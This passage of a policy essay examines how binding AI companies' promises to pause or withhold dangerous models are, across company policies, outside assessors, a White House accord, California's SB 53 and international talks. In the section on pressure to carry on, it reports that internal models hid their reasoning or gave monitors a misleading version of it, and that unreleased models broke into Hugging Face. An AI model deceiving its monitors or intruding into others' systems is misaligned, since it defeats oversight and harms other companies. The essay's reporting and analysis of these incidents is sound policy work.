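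The person who led the rewrite also wrote the essay. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

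The author had also been pushing for the change for about a year, which counts against the idea that Anthropic dropped the promise so that it could release one particular model. But it makes the company look less candid. In May 2025, Anthropic was still presenting the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models, while someone who would lead its rewrite was already arguing against that commitment.

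Anthropic's defenders argue that a one-sided pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Whether this is a good argument depends on how dangerous the paused model is. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that a pause would cut this to 0.5%. Suppose also that a careless rival might take the lead during the pause, with probability h, and that this would add 2 percentage points to the risk. Pausing is then right if

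h × 2 < 0.5

which means that h must be below 25%. A company a few months ahead might reasonably think the chance was higher than that and carry on.

Suppose the model carries a 5% risk, which the pause would again cut to 0.5%. Pausing removes 4.5 points of risk and adds at most 2, so it is right even if the rival is certain to take the lead. The argument about rivals is therefore weakest for the models that companies wrote their promises to cover, those whose risk they could not bring down to an acceptable level. The argument is stronger if the rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, which is quite likely when companies use similar methods. One company's pause then only postpones the danger, and a pause is much more useful if all the companies observe it.

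Both accounts of the change are partly right. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to be bound by it and thought that would do more harm than good. That judgement may have been sound in 2026, but the company could have foreseen the competition in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought Anthropic did better to give up its commitments openly than to break them silently later (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That seems right, since governments and rivals make worse plans if they count on a pause that will not come.

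### Models that companies held back

AI companies do sometimes delay releasing a model. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, though it had few paying customers to lose at the time. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until the following March, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become famous. Anthropic says it waited partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. The delay probably hurt its business a great deal, though nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

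Neither company had a written policy that required it to wait. The same seems to be largely true of the delays in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively but has not said by how much, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its new monitoring is a continuing expense, adding about 20% to its computing needs by Constantin's account. The decision to stop was easier than it would have been on suspicion alone, because the hazard had already got out and harmed another company.

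On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although there had been no accident. Staff used the time to work on security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

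Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 a week earlier, rose about 8% to nearly $99 that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a longer pause.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. But Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström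 supposes that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Häggström's criticism is fair if the 14 days are Anthropic's final offer. They may still be useful as an experiment, because the company will learn what it loses by waiting, and Amodei says it may lengthen them, though it may equally shorten them.

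### The pressure to carry on

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profits first.

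OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". All the promises to withhold a model from the public leave a gap if the company keeps using the model internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

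The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources also see the models, and they are describing the situation for which the companies wrote their policies in 2023 and 2024.

Anthropic's spending commitments put pressure on it not to stop. Its share prospectus disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue has been growing very fast, so Anthropic may be able to pay much sooner, but only if that growth continues. A company that stops training still owes money for the computers, although it can use some of them to serve existing customers. Anthropic could have paused in 2023 without anything like these debts. The contracts are a much stronger commitment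 to continue than the safety policy is to stop, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy on its own but needs its suppliers' consent to change the contracts.

### Who can waive the promise

A company's own policy binds it only as long as its leaders want it to. Anthropic's board could change version 2.2 of its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to approve the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, which gives it better information but does not let it veto a model.

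In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar arrangements, announced in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for publication to wait. Outside assessors make it much harder to break a promise in secret, and METR's finding on the pace of Anthropic's progress came out in the same month as the company's stock market debut, when silence would have been convenient for Anthropic. But assessors cannot stop a training run, and both companies invited them voluntarily and could decline to renew their access, though doing so would be public and embarrassing.

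**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has kept its promises. The accord does not require anyone to pause or withhold a model, and any signatory can withdraw. Axios described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration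 was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it becomes binding, a president can let it lapse without telling Congress.

**Statute.** California's SB 53, which requires the incident reports described in the previous section, also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This makes a company's promise a legal duty, but the company still writes the promise. It can change the framework, even dropping what it promised, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The state's attorney general can also decide not to sue, and Congress could override the law.

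A limit set by law would be much harder for a company to escape, because only legislators could change it, although a regulator might still enforce it weakly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes federal legislation with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a way to govern the pace of the whole field. States could go further. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports keeping state laws and legal liability but doubts the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic wants to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, and Mowshowitz objects that this also makes others race faster.

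OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first policy by publishing similar frameworks within eight months. Both later weakened their promises with clauses about rivals, so one company's example does not seem to be enough. A law that applied to every American developer would remove most of the reason for those clauses.

**Agreements between states.** Such a law would not bind foreign competitors. At Seoul in 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, OpenAI was still asking the industry to agree on thresholds, and its proposal left the exact limit open. Any government could waive such an agreement by withdrawing, or by quietly letting its own companies exceed the limit if the others had no way to check. The United States and China, the two countries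 that matter most, have not reached such an agreement with each other. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although a summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each government learn sooner of an accident in the other's country, but it would not commit either to stopping anything.
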